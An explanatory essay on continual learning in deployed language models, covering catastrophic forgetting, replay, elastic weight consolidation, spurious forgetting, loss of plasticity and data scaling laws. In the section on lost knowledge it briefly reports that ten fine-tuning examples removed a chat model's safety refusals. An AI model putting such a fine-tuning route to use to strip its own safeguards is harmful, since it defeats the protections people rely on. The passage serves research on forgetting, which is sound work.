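# Continual learning in deployed language models: why it is hard, what partly works, and whether the parts can be combined

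## What continual learning means for a deployed language model

Continual learning is the ability to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping what is still valid from earlier ones. People do this all their lives. A new employee, for example, makes fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first and keeps the skills they already had. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a great deal before their release and then mostly stop. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a user who explains something to a model on Monday has to explain it again in a new conversation on Tuesday, unless the software around the model kept a note.

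The difficulty is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described how training a small network on a second task could erase what it had learned from the first. Millions of people now work every day with systems that have this limitation, so it helps to know at what stage a model learns.

### How a model is made, used and replaced

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives a toy example with a three-word vocabulary, in which the model assigns 0.659 to "cat", 0.242 to "ball" and 0.099 to "car" after "The dog chased". The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it calculates these probabilities.

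Training measures how wrong such a prediction was with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.42 if the document continues with "cat" and about 2.31 if it continues with "car". Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The gradient is the list of these slopes, and a gradient step moves every trainable weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

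Pretraining repeats this over a huge collection of text, between 1 and 20 trillion tokens by Krishnamurthy's figures. Post-training adds more gradient steps, guided by human ratings of the model's answers or by tasks whose answers a program can check. The gradient steps end when the developer releases the model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* commits the company to leaving the weights behind an existing model name unchanged and to giving an improved version a new name and its own retirement date. Anthropic does alter the request routing, safety filters and sampling software around the model, which can change its behaviour slightly without any learning.

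Knowledge in the weights therefore stops at an approximate date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from public text up to July 2025, but Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives January 2025 as the limit of its most reliable knowledge, presumably because people keep writing about events for months after they happen.

After release, new information reaches the model through the context window, the text it can read at once when producing its next output. The window holds the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and any notes that the surrounding software has fetched. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from January 2026, reported that several models had windows of one to two million tokens. A model shown three invoices filled in to a company's odd house style will often fill in the fourth correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's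 weights, so the examples have to be supplied again in each new session.

Eventually the developer replaces the model. Transformer describes this as retraining on everything the old model had learned plus the new material. A reader objected below the article that developers can also continue training from the existing weights, mixing in some old data to limit forgetting. The reader has a point, since Krishnamurthy notes that even the teaching code he uses lets a programmer load a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) and resume training from there. What counts as continual learning depends partly on whether a new version starts from the old one or from scratch.

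### Learning in the weights and outside them

Researchers have been loose with the term for a long time. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) already complained that people used "continual", "lifelong" and "multi-task" learning interchangeably. For language models the clearest formula comes from *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on chains of professional assignments:

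(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the weights, and s is whatever the system keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures or a database of past cases. The experience available at stage n is e, and U is the procedure that produces the new state from the old state and e. The harness is the software that maintains s, puts the relevant parts of it into the context window and carries out the model's actions. The formula alone fits any system that changes, including one that gets steadily worse. Continual learning also requires that later performance improve and that useful earlier abilities survive.

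The words "useful" and "still valid" matter in these definitions because an assistant that remembers last year's tax rate after the rate has changed has retained an error. AI Engineer (2026) makes the same point on its page for a talk about another test of continual learning, saying that a system has to revise its beliefs when new evidence arrives, not just retain them.

A system can meet these demands by two routes, which *Panini* (2026) and much of the literature call parametric and non-parametric. The parametric route changes θ by further training. The non-parametric route changes only s, so the update returns (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). Notes are quick to write, easy to read and easy to delete, and each user can have a separate set. But they help only when the harness finds the right one and it fits in the window. A change in the weights takes up no room in the window, and it can improve or damage anything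 the model does.

The second route can make a model better with experience, which is a reason to call it learning. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), researchers gave a frozen model that operated a mock Gmail a "playbook" of written advice distilled from its earlier attempts, and the share of three-step jobs it completed rose from 32.4% to 46.5%. Transformer reserves the word "learning" for changes to weights, and compares an assistant with a memory feature to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form memories and tattoos clues on himself. *Panini* offers a comparison from neurology instead. Patients with damage to the hippocampus can still pick up motor skills and general knowledge, but cannot form new memories of events. If the analogy holds, a system that learned only through its weights would also be missing something. I would not rest much on either comparison,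 because brains are weak evidence about transformer models.

Long context windows, knowledge editing, personalisation and periodic retraining can each be a component of continual learning, but none of them guarantees it. A context window sets how much a model can read at once, and its contents don't outlast the session by themselves. Even within the session, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes, results can depend strongly on where in the input the relevant passage sits. In knowledge editing, an engineer alters selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about one chosen fact. Personalisation fits a system to one user, but an assistant can store "prefers metric units" without becoming better at any task. With periodic retraining, the developer improves the model on a schedule, usually for all users at once.

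### Four hard cases

Definitions of continual learning differ mainly in what they include. Krishnamurthy's is the strictest about where learning happens. He requires updates to the weights on successive bodies of data and excludes in-context learning, which he calls "ephemeral and memoryless". *Continual Learning Exam* includes changes to the weights or to lasting state around them. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), give the broadest definition, with three levels of adaptation: within a session, through an external store, and in the parameters after release.

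*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) is about agents that learn from rewards. It defines a continual learning agent as one that never stops searching for better behaviour, and a continual problem as one where the best agents are all of this kind. Whether an agent should keep learning therefore depends on the world it acts in. If one fixed way of behaving were good enough for ever, the agent should stop searching. Oddly, an agent can meet the definition without ever behaving well.

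The definitions differ as follows when applied to four practical cases. Some entries are inferences, because the works do not discuss every case.

| Case | Weight updates only | Weights or lasting stores | Any adaptation after release | Search that never ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with a notes file | No | Yes, if later work improves | Yes | Yes, while new notes keep changing its behaviour |
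| New checkpoint every month | Yes | Yes, if each builds on the last | Only if it learns from use | Not for a single checkpoint |
| One very long session | No | Only if something outlasts it | Yes | No, because the session ends |
| One corrected fact | One update, no sequence | One update, no sequence | Yes, if the correction comes from use | No |

The notes file is the most common case in practice. However, a notes file can meet the definition and grow for a year without improving the work. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) calls agents that rewrite their own harness "natural candidates" for continual learning, but points out that their reported gains come from tests on a single, unchanging domain.

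Whether monthly checkpoints count as continual learning depends on what one takes the learner to be. Krishnamurthy describes this arrangement when he writes that providers carry out continual learning centrally, in cycles of weeks to months. But each released model is still frozen, and a user's correction has no effect until the next release, if it has any then. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, describes a learning rule of this sort as a series of non-continual problems. If the learner is the company and its models together, the series can qualify, provided each version inherits something from the one before. A developer who starts from random weights every month releases a better product each time, but no learning carries over in the weights.

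A long session is a harder case. Suppose an agent works for three weeks in one unbroken context, makes an error on the first day and avoids it from then on. It meets the definition at the top of this section for those three weeks, but what it learned is lost when the session is closed. *Cortex* (2026) offers a way to measure this loss, the "context gap", which is how much better a model does with the material in its window than without it. A large gap means that the model could use the information but failed to keep it. If the model does badly in both conditions, it may lack the ability, and better memory would not help. In current products, the boundary between context and weights matters because the agent's three weeks of learning never cross it. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* calls that boundary artificial, since natural learning runs across every timescale from milliseconds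 to a lifetime, which may be right about brains.

Correcting one fact is a single update, so it is not continual learning under most definitions, but it illustrates the problem well on a small scale. A model told that a company has a new chief executive should also change its answer about who signs the annual report, while leaving the company's founding date alone. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* lists what learning a fact involves beyond repeating it: replacing outdated beliefs, recognising indirect references, combining the fact with older knowledge and recalling it when a question only implies it.

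### Four ways the world can change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes, whether through updates to weights, prompt or memory. Its main contribution to the definition is the question of what kind of change the learner faces.

New domains are the classical kind. For example, an assistant that has taken a restaurant's bookings for a year now has to do the payroll as well, without losing its ability to take bookings. When a fact changes, the task stays the same but one answer becomes wrong. If a clinic moves, for instance, its address changes but its telephone number and the doctor's name do not. The learner then has to overwrite the old answer, and the paper calls the failure to do this properly "catastrophic memorizing", a term chosen to mirror "catastrophic forgetting".

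Slow drift has no such moment of change. A family's weekly shopping shifts as the children grow up, but no single week's list contradicts the one before. The learner has to keep the patterns that persist and ignore one-off exceptions, such as a week when everybody had flu. The researchers' example is company filings from 2015 to 2020, in which some ways of describing risk lasted and others no longer meant much after Covid.

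The last kind of change comes from the agent itself. For example, an assistant might move a dental appointment to Thursday and, an hour later, have to fit the user's lunch around it. In the researchers' Gmail version, the agent creates a label, renames it and must then apply it under its new name. This case differs somewhat from the others because much of it is bookkeeping, which an agent could handle by checking the current state of the calendar. Learning here means getting better at such chains of actions over many attempts.

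The four kinds require different behavior from a learner. A changed fact needs a quick, local overwrite, but a learner that overwrites too readily does poorly under slow drift. A method can therefore do very well on one kind and poorly on another, and no method in the paper's comparison did well on all four.

### Keeping the old, learning the new, and doing it from few examples

Behind these conflicting demands is the stability-plasticity trade-off. Stability means that old abilities survive new learning. Plasticity is the capacity to learn new things in the first place. The two compete because a network stores many abilities in the same weights, so a step that helps with the new material can disturb the old. Krishnamurthy writes a common compromise as a single quantity to minimise, over a small set of trainable weights ϑ:

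loss on the new data + λ · Ω(ϑ, ϑ_old)

The term Ω is a penalty that grows as weight changes distort what the model learned before, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0, this is ordinary further training, with no protection for old knowledge. When λ is very large, the model keeps its old knowledge but learns almost nothing new. Stored notes also involve some of this trade-off, because once a file of limited length is full, adding a line means removing an old one.

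Sample efficiency is a separate property. It describes how few examples or trials a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Neural networks tend to need many. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik describe learning by trial and error as extremely sample-inefficient in a March 2026 paper, which The Indian Express covered in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*.

Deployment combines the two problems. During pretraining, a network sees an important fact in many documents, mixed in with other material. A deployed model sees few examples, usually once each, in whatever order they arrive. A user who explains a refund policy expects to do so only once, but one small gradient step on that explanation will probably change very little. A large step, or many steps on the same few sentences, may store the policy in the weights, but it also disturbs everything else the weights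 encode, and a week of only refund questions contains no old material to counteract this.

A learner that needed fewer examples could make smaller changes for each thing it learned, and so would forget less. Language models can already learn many new tasks from a handful of examples in the context window, but they have no general way to retain what they learn there.

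## Why further training erases old knowledge and can stop new learning

A gradient step uses only the examples in the current batch, and nothing in its calculation protects what the weights already encode. The step can therefore erase earlier learning, even in a model with only two weights.

### Forgetting with two weights

The model multiplies each of two input numbers by a weight and adds the results:

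answer = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose both weights start at 0, and the model must first learn that the input (1,1) should give 2. With squared error as the loss, each gradient step moves the weights along the direction of the input, so w₁ and w₂ rise together until both equal 1 and the output is 2.

Next the model has to learn that the input (1,0) should give 0. It answers 1. The weight w₂ doesn't affect this answer because its input is 0. Training therefore doesn't change w₂ and lowers w₁ from 1 to 0. With weights (0,1), the model answers (1,0) correctly, but its answer to (1,1) has fallen from 2 to 1.

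The model had enough capacity for both examples, since the weights (0,2) solve them both. It missed that solution because of the order of training. While it was learning (1,0), no example pushed w₂ up. If training alternates between the two examples, the answer to (1,1) at the end of each round is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2.

How much damage a step does depends on how far the inputs overlap. A step that learns an input b changes the weights by some multiple c of b, and this changes the answer to an older input a by

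c · (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)

The sum in brackets is the dot product of the two inputs. It is 1 for (1,1) and (1,0), and 0 for inputs at right angles, which do not interfere. If the second example had been (1,−1) with target 2, training would have moved the weights from (1,1) to (2,0). Both weights would have changed, but the input (1,1) would still have given 2, so the model would have forgotten nothing.

In a deep network, the relevant overlap is between the signals arriving at each layer, and training changes those signals too. The rule still holds in simplified models of how a network stores facts. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) derives it for a small memory in which every fact has a key, a vector that represents the fact's subject. A new fact disturbs an old one in proportion to the dot product of their keys.

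Putting all inputs at right angles would prevent training on one from spoiling the answers to others, but it would be a mistake. Overlap also lets a network apply what it learned about one input to a similar one.

McCloskey and Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the interference can be. They taught a small network 17 addition facts involving the number one, then 17 involving the number two. After a single round of training on the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. It even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Adding hidden units, changing the learning rate and freezing some of the connections did not help enough. In a second experiment, the network easily learned two lists of paired items when they were mixed together, but when it was taught one list after the other, it lost nearly all of the first at a point where human subjects still remembered about half.

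Roger Ratcliff found the same problem in 1990 in models of recognition memory, and using larger networks did not prevent it there either. By the time Robert French reviewed the subject in 1999, researchers mostly attributed the problem to overlapping representations in the hidden layers.

### Replay, weight penalties and why they fall short

Going back and forth between old and new examples is the simplest form of replay. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, write the general version as

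L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

where L_replay is a loss on old material and λ sets how much it counts. It can be the usual loss for predicting the next token of old text. It can also be a KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on that text have moved away from those of the original model.

Replay is awkward for large models because it needs old data. Pretraining collections are enormous, and the developers of most open-weight models have not published theirs, so anyone else who trains the model further cannot replay the original data. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also cites the storage burden and the unresolved privacy problem of keeping raw samples. The privacy problem would be worst for an assistant that learned from its users' conversations.

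But a language model can write its own replay data. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them, and add modulo 1000. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks each time it learned a new one. The forgetting disappeared when a frozen copy of the model generated examples of the earlier tasks to include in training.

They then prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, with only the marker that opens a document. It generated passages that resembled pretraining text, such as the start of an article about a clinical trial. By applying a KL penalty on such passages, they could teach the model Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, with almost no drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge.

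Replay cannot add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then taught it Spanish. Every improvement in Spanish made its English worse, even with replay. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without losing English. Unlike the two-weight model, the heavily trained one lacked capacity. This could matter in practice, because developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may train it on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Replay also preserves outdated predictions unless someone removes them from the replay text.

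Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs no old data during the new training. After the first task, the method records the value θ*ᵢ of every weight and a score Fᵢ for its importance. Training on the next task then minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Fᵢ comes from the Fisher information. It is the squared slope of the log-probability of the model's output with respect to weight i, averaged over old examples. A high Fᵢ means that a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the old predictions. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and it pulls harder on the important weights.

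The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for how a change in one weight can make up for a change in another. In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for the input (1,1), so both have a score of 1. The new example pulls w₁ towards 0 and the penalty pulls it back towards 1. With λ = 1 and half the squared error as the loss, w₁ stops at 0.5. The model then answers 1.5 where it should answer 2, and 0.5 where it should answer 0. Changing λ only moves the error from one answer to the other. Training never reaches (0,2), where the rise in w₂ would make up for the fall in w₁. A table of scores for every pair of weights would fix this, but for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries.

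Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, compared several of these methods. They pretrained a model on the birthdays, employers and other details of 100,000 invented people, and trained it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people and tested it on the old questions.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
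|---|---|---|
| Plain further training | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁶ | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁷ | 9.3% | 94.4% |
| Gradient projection (attention layers) | 13.3% | 99.9% |
| Replay of examples the model wrote | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers, stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

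EWC hardly helped, and a stronger penalty reduced new learning without preserving old knowledge. EWC's importance scores were poor at identifying the bottom layers, where most of the harmful change occurred. Gradient projection applies the right-angle idea directly by removing the part of each training step that points in a known harmful direction. But when the researchers measured that direction in ten trial runs, it varied considerably, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4 (1 would mean identical directions).

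Self-written replay may have worked worse for Zheng's model than for Marek and colleagues because the tests were very different. Fewer than a fifth of the examples that Zheng's model wrote were usable, and many of the rest contained invented answers. A made-up birthday teaches the model something false, whereas a made-up article about a clinical trial can still exercise its general knowledge of English and medicine. In their most successful runs, Marek and colleagues also matched the old model's full probabilities instead of treating each sampled word as correct. This explanation is a guess, since neither group ran both versions on the same test.

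Later methods try to limit the damage in other ways, such as training a model on its own outputs or changing only a few of its weights.

### Do larger models forget less?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that forgetting has become a smaller problem as models have grown. Wider networks tend to have sparser gradients, and their gradients for different tasks tend to be closer to perpendicular, at least in work on images. The essay also notes that developers train language models in stages with very different data, and that if forgetting were severe, the later stages would ruin what the model learned in the earlier ones.

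That argument is good, but it applies to training a developer has planned. The developer chooses the mixture of data, tunes each stage and tests the result before release. A model that learned from whatever its users typed each day would have none of these protections.

Studies that directly measured the effect of model size on forgetting disagree. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forgot less among models with equal pretraining loss, though the models in most of their experiments had at most 46 million parameters. In *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 kept its skill in untrained language pairs much better than the 0.5-billion version. But *RL's Razor* (2025) tested Qwen2.5 at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions and found the same trade-off between old and new performance at every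 size, although the larger models started with better general abilities. *CapTrack* (2026) pooled models from several families and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, except that small models lost more of their ability to handle citations.

By contrast, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that larger models forgot more during fine-tuning, and suggests that their advantage holds mainly in training on large bodies of data. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a study by Luo and colleagues as evidence that forgetting worsens with model size, while *RL's Razor* cites what seems to be the same study for the opposite conclusion.

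Part of the disagreement may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found a threshold above which old abilities collapse. The collapse also occurred in a 14-billion-parameter model, but a suitable learning rate gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. A comparison that uses one learning rate for all model sizes might therefore measure how well that rate suits each model. However, in experiments by Marek and colleagues, halving an already low rate doubled the number of training steps without further benefit. With replay, they could use a high rate and still avoid most of the forgetting.

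The measured loss also depends on the choice of test. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, most of the loss was in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, a mathematical solution or a reply that follows instructions. Tests that don't require writing showed much less loss. The finding of almost no loss for Verilog is based on three multiple-choice tests, so it may somewhat understate the loss.

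The amount and kind of new data have clearer effects than model size. In the translation experiments, further training on about 100,000 sentences did little harm in most cases, but after 54 million sentences some specialised translation models scored close to zero on language pairs left out of the training. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that text unlike the pretraining data causes more forgetting, and that mixing in pretraining data helps most there. Its fitted formulas predicted forgetting with an average error of about 0.5%. A developer could use such a formula to plan a training run, but it would be much harder to use for a stream of new data whose content nobody knows in advance.

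### Lost knowledge and lost access

A model that stops giving a correct answer may still have the information in its weights. Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy on old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of new training. So few steps seemed unlikely to erase facts about 100,000 people.

To check, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model could get them right only if it still stored them. It scored 96%. That score counts only fully correct answers, while the 10% figure requires only the first token to be right, so the comparison probably understates how much the model had kept. Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". They saw a similar pattern in a chat model's safety training, where ten examples were enough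 to destroy its refusals and ten others restored them.

Palit and colleagues found that lost answers can return without any training on old data. They trained a model on two sets of invented people, A and B, and drew the answers about each set from a separate list. For example, people in A might come from one group of cities and people in B from another. The researchers then trained the model only on new people, with answers from B's list. Its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined again.

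Their simplified memory explains why. It gives each fact i the key

kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1−α) · eᵢ

The vector μ is common to all facts, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α is the size of the shared part. For example, questions about people's home towns all have the same form, so their keys are similar. The specific parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any two keys is about α. Learning a new fact therefore shifts the model's outputs for all the old ones. When the new answers all come from one list, these shifts point the same way and the outputs for the old facts move together. The model begins to favour answers from that list, so it gets the facts about A wrong, but the differences between those facts are preserved.

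The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, a standard component of language models that keeps the size of the internal signal fixed, so a large common shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. This does not matter at first, but later the model can get the individual new facts right only if the shift shrinks. Training therefore reverses the shift, and the facts about A become readable again. Meanwhile, small overlaps between the specific parts of the keys keep adding up and cause the slow decline at the end, which does not reverse.

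The researchers then repeated the experiment on a real language model, OLMo 2 with 1 billion parameters. When they trained it on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, it went through the same collapse and recovery. When they trained it on real products and their manufacturers, the old facts did not come back. The type of product is a clue to the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training never removes it. The researchers could still restore most of the old facts by removing the strongest direction from each weight matrix's update, though the model then lost some of the new facts. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

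New knowledge in ordinary use is probably more like the products than the invented people, because facts about the world tend to come with clues. If so, access will rarely recover on its own, and a developer would have to repair it.

There is no general figure for how much forgetting is only lost access. Lost access accounted for by far the larger share in Zheng's experiment with invented people. The OLMo result covers one small model, and Palit and colleagues say that this kind of recovery is likely to be weaker on real data. Users get a wrong answer either way, but the distinction matters to engineers because a few old examples may repair lost access, while the model has to relearn erased facts.

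### When a network stops learning

Further training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new, which matters even when forgetting is acceptable. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) demonstrated this with long sequences of tasks.

Their main test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired up its 1,000 categories to make a series of simple tasks, such as telling cats from houses. For each pair, the network trained on 1,200 small images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 others. The tasks did not get harder over time, so falling scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of the images correctly. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers to learn useful features,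 and at some learning rates it did worse.

A second test used CIFAR-100, another image collection, and added five categories at a time until the network had all 100. The researchers kept training on the old categories as well, so that forgetting would not affect the result. They compared this network with one trained from scratch on the same categories. The earlier training helped at first but hurt accuracy after 40 categories, and with all 100 the continually trained network was 5% less accurate than the fresh one.

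The last demonstration used a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by trial and error. With constant friction under its feet, the ant improved for about 3 million time steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps, it was failing every attempt. This showed both forgetting and loss of plasticity, because the ant lost a good way of walking and then could not learn it again.

Dormant units are one reason a network can stop learning. A ReLU, a common type of unit, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a unit's weights change so that it outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero. Gradient steps then no longer change the weights leading into it, and the unit may stay dormant permanently. In a series of 800 tasks with scrambled images of handwritten digits, up to a quarter of the units became dormant at one learning rate. The weights also grew larger,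 which tends to slow learning, and the remaining units became more alike. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, left even more units dormant, about 60%.

The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes an ordinary gradient step and adds one to the age of every hidden unit.
2. It updates each unit's utility u, a running average of how strongly the unit affects the next layer: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 · |h| · Σ|w_out|. Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights.
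3. It adds a small fraction of the units above a minimum age to a running count. When the count passes one, it picks the old enough unit with the lowest utility.
4. It gives that unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

The new unit's outgoing weights start at zero, so it doesn't change the network's outputs when it is added. They also give it zero utility, which would make it the next candidate for replacement, so units can't be replaced until they reach a minimum age. Replacement is rare. In the 512-unit last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, it happened about once every 200 steps.

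With this change, the CIFAR-100 network no longer fell behind the fresh one, and the ImageNet network kept learning for 5,000 tasks. At the end it needed about 10 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy, compared with about 125 for a new network. A simpler method, pulling all weights gently towards zero, also preserved plasticity in many cases, and adding a little random noise as well sometimes worked better.

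Continual backpropagation does not prevent forgetting. It measures a unit's usefulness only on current data, so it could reset a unit that mattered for an earlier task. Richard Sutton, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, has since called forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the algorithm, according to the summary of Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The paper itself only suggests keeping a longer record of each unit's usefulness as a possible approach.

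### Plasticity in language models

Dohare and colleagues did not test language models, because a systematic study would have been far too expensive. They also expected their method to bring little benefit in ordinary fine-tuning, which involves only a few tasks.

Language models may lose less plasticity than the networks in the *Nature* paper. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says that layer normalisation and weight decay, both common in these models, can substantially reduce the loss. It also mentions an argument that the problem comes partly from abrupt switches between artificial tasks. Dohare and colleagues found that normalisation eventually made things worse, but they used a different kind, which relies on statistics from a stream of examples. Many language models also use units that are smoother than the ReLU and less likely to become completely inactive. Smoother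 units may not be enough, since a very small test network lost some plasticity with all six types of unit that Dohare and colleagues tried.

Long pretraining might also make it harder for models to learn new things. Marek and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Springer and colleagues that reports this effect, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. However, Marek and colleagues' own heavily trained models could still learn a new language if they were allowed to forget enough of the old one. The problem therefore looks more like a shortage of capacity than dead units.

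None of these experiments updated a language model thousands of times in a row. The longest sequences in Zheng and colleagues' main real-world tests have ten tasks, whereas the decline in the *Nature* paper built up over hundreds or thousands of tasks. If each update counted as a task, a model updated daily would take about five and a half years to reach 2,000 tasks, and one updated hourly would take less than three months.

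## Why neural networks need so many examples

"Sample efficiency" can refer to three quantities. The best known is the amount of text needed in pretraining to produce a competent model. The second is the number of times a finished model has to see a new fact during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) before it can use that fact. The third is the number of attempts a model needs to master a task in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for its own attempts.

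These figures can differ enormously for one model. A language model trained on ten thousand times as many words as a child encounters does not necessarily need ten thousand explanations of a refund policy to learn it.

### Words a child hears and tokens a model reads

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words. Large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more and still do worse than people on many tests. The largest current training datasets contain up to 20 trillion tokens, according to Krishnamurthy, or roughly 15 trillion English words. That is about 150,000 times the child's 100 million.

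BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, to train good language models on a child-sized amount of text. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the larger amount as close to what a person might encounter in their first 13 years. The standard rules allow ten passes over the text but don't limit computation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). In 2025, the smaller-track entry that did best on language-processing tasks learned by filling in hidden words, and changed which words it hid as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, the 2026 call by Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

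One objection to the comparison is that a child's brain does not start from random weights, so perhaps evolution should count as a kind of pretraining. But the human genome holds only about 6 billion bits, fewer than the 16 billion in a model with a billion 16-bit weights, and it has to describe the whole body, which leaves little room for a vocabulary. Evolution more plausibly supplied a good layout for the brain and good rules for learning. If so, these help explain why children need fewer examples, and engineers might hope to find equally good rules for machines.

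Children also see and handle the things people talk about, and can ask questions. This probably helps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth learn to talk too. In the 2024 competition, no entry in the track that combined text with images beat the organisers' baseline models. That may only mean nobody yet knows how to use images well at this scale.

A better objection is that a large model learns a wider range of things than any 13-year-old knows, including chemistry, contract law, several programming languages and dozens of human languages. Allowing for this breadth would shrink the ratio, though nobody can say by how much. But it would not explain why models trained on far more words than a child hears still lag behind people on some basic tests of language.

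Small models trained on so little text may also be poor evidence about how children learn. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that what such a model learns depends mostly on its architecture, training algorithm and starting weights. A winning BabyLM entry can therefore be useful to engineers without showing how a child learns.

### How slowly the loss falls

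Researchers describe the return on extra pretraining text with a scaling law:

L(D) = E + B/D^b

D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss on text the model has not seen. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. More data reduces only the second term, and the exponent b determines how quickly. To halve that term, D must grow by a factor of 2^(1/b).

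In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated b at 0.28, which makes the factor about 12. They also estimated E at 1.69 and B at 411, so a trillion tokens would leave 0.18 of reducible loss. Getting that down to 0.09 would take about 12 trillion tokens, and halving it again about 140 trillion, seven times Krishnamurthy's upper figure. (Their full formula has another term for model size, which I leave out here.)

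The factor of 12 is uncertain. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the DeepMind data from a published graph and found b to be about 0.37, which would lower the factor to between 6 and 7. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, which would raise it to between 18 and 20. However, Kim, Kotha and colleagues measured the best loss a model could reach from a limited amount of text with unlimited computation, so their result doesn't directly contradict the others.

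The formula also fits poorly when a model reads the same text many times. It implies that having less text raises the loss of a small model and a large model by the same amount. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the increase was greater for larger models, and proposed a formula in which model size and the amount of text interact.

### Getting more from the same text

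Developers care about this because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of text. The obvious response is to train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on repeated text for up to about four passes is nearly as good as training on new text, and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) still starts from that result. After that the benefit shrinks, and eventually the model overfits, meaning it keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 150 million parameters trained on 75 million tokens performed best after 16 passes and then got worse.

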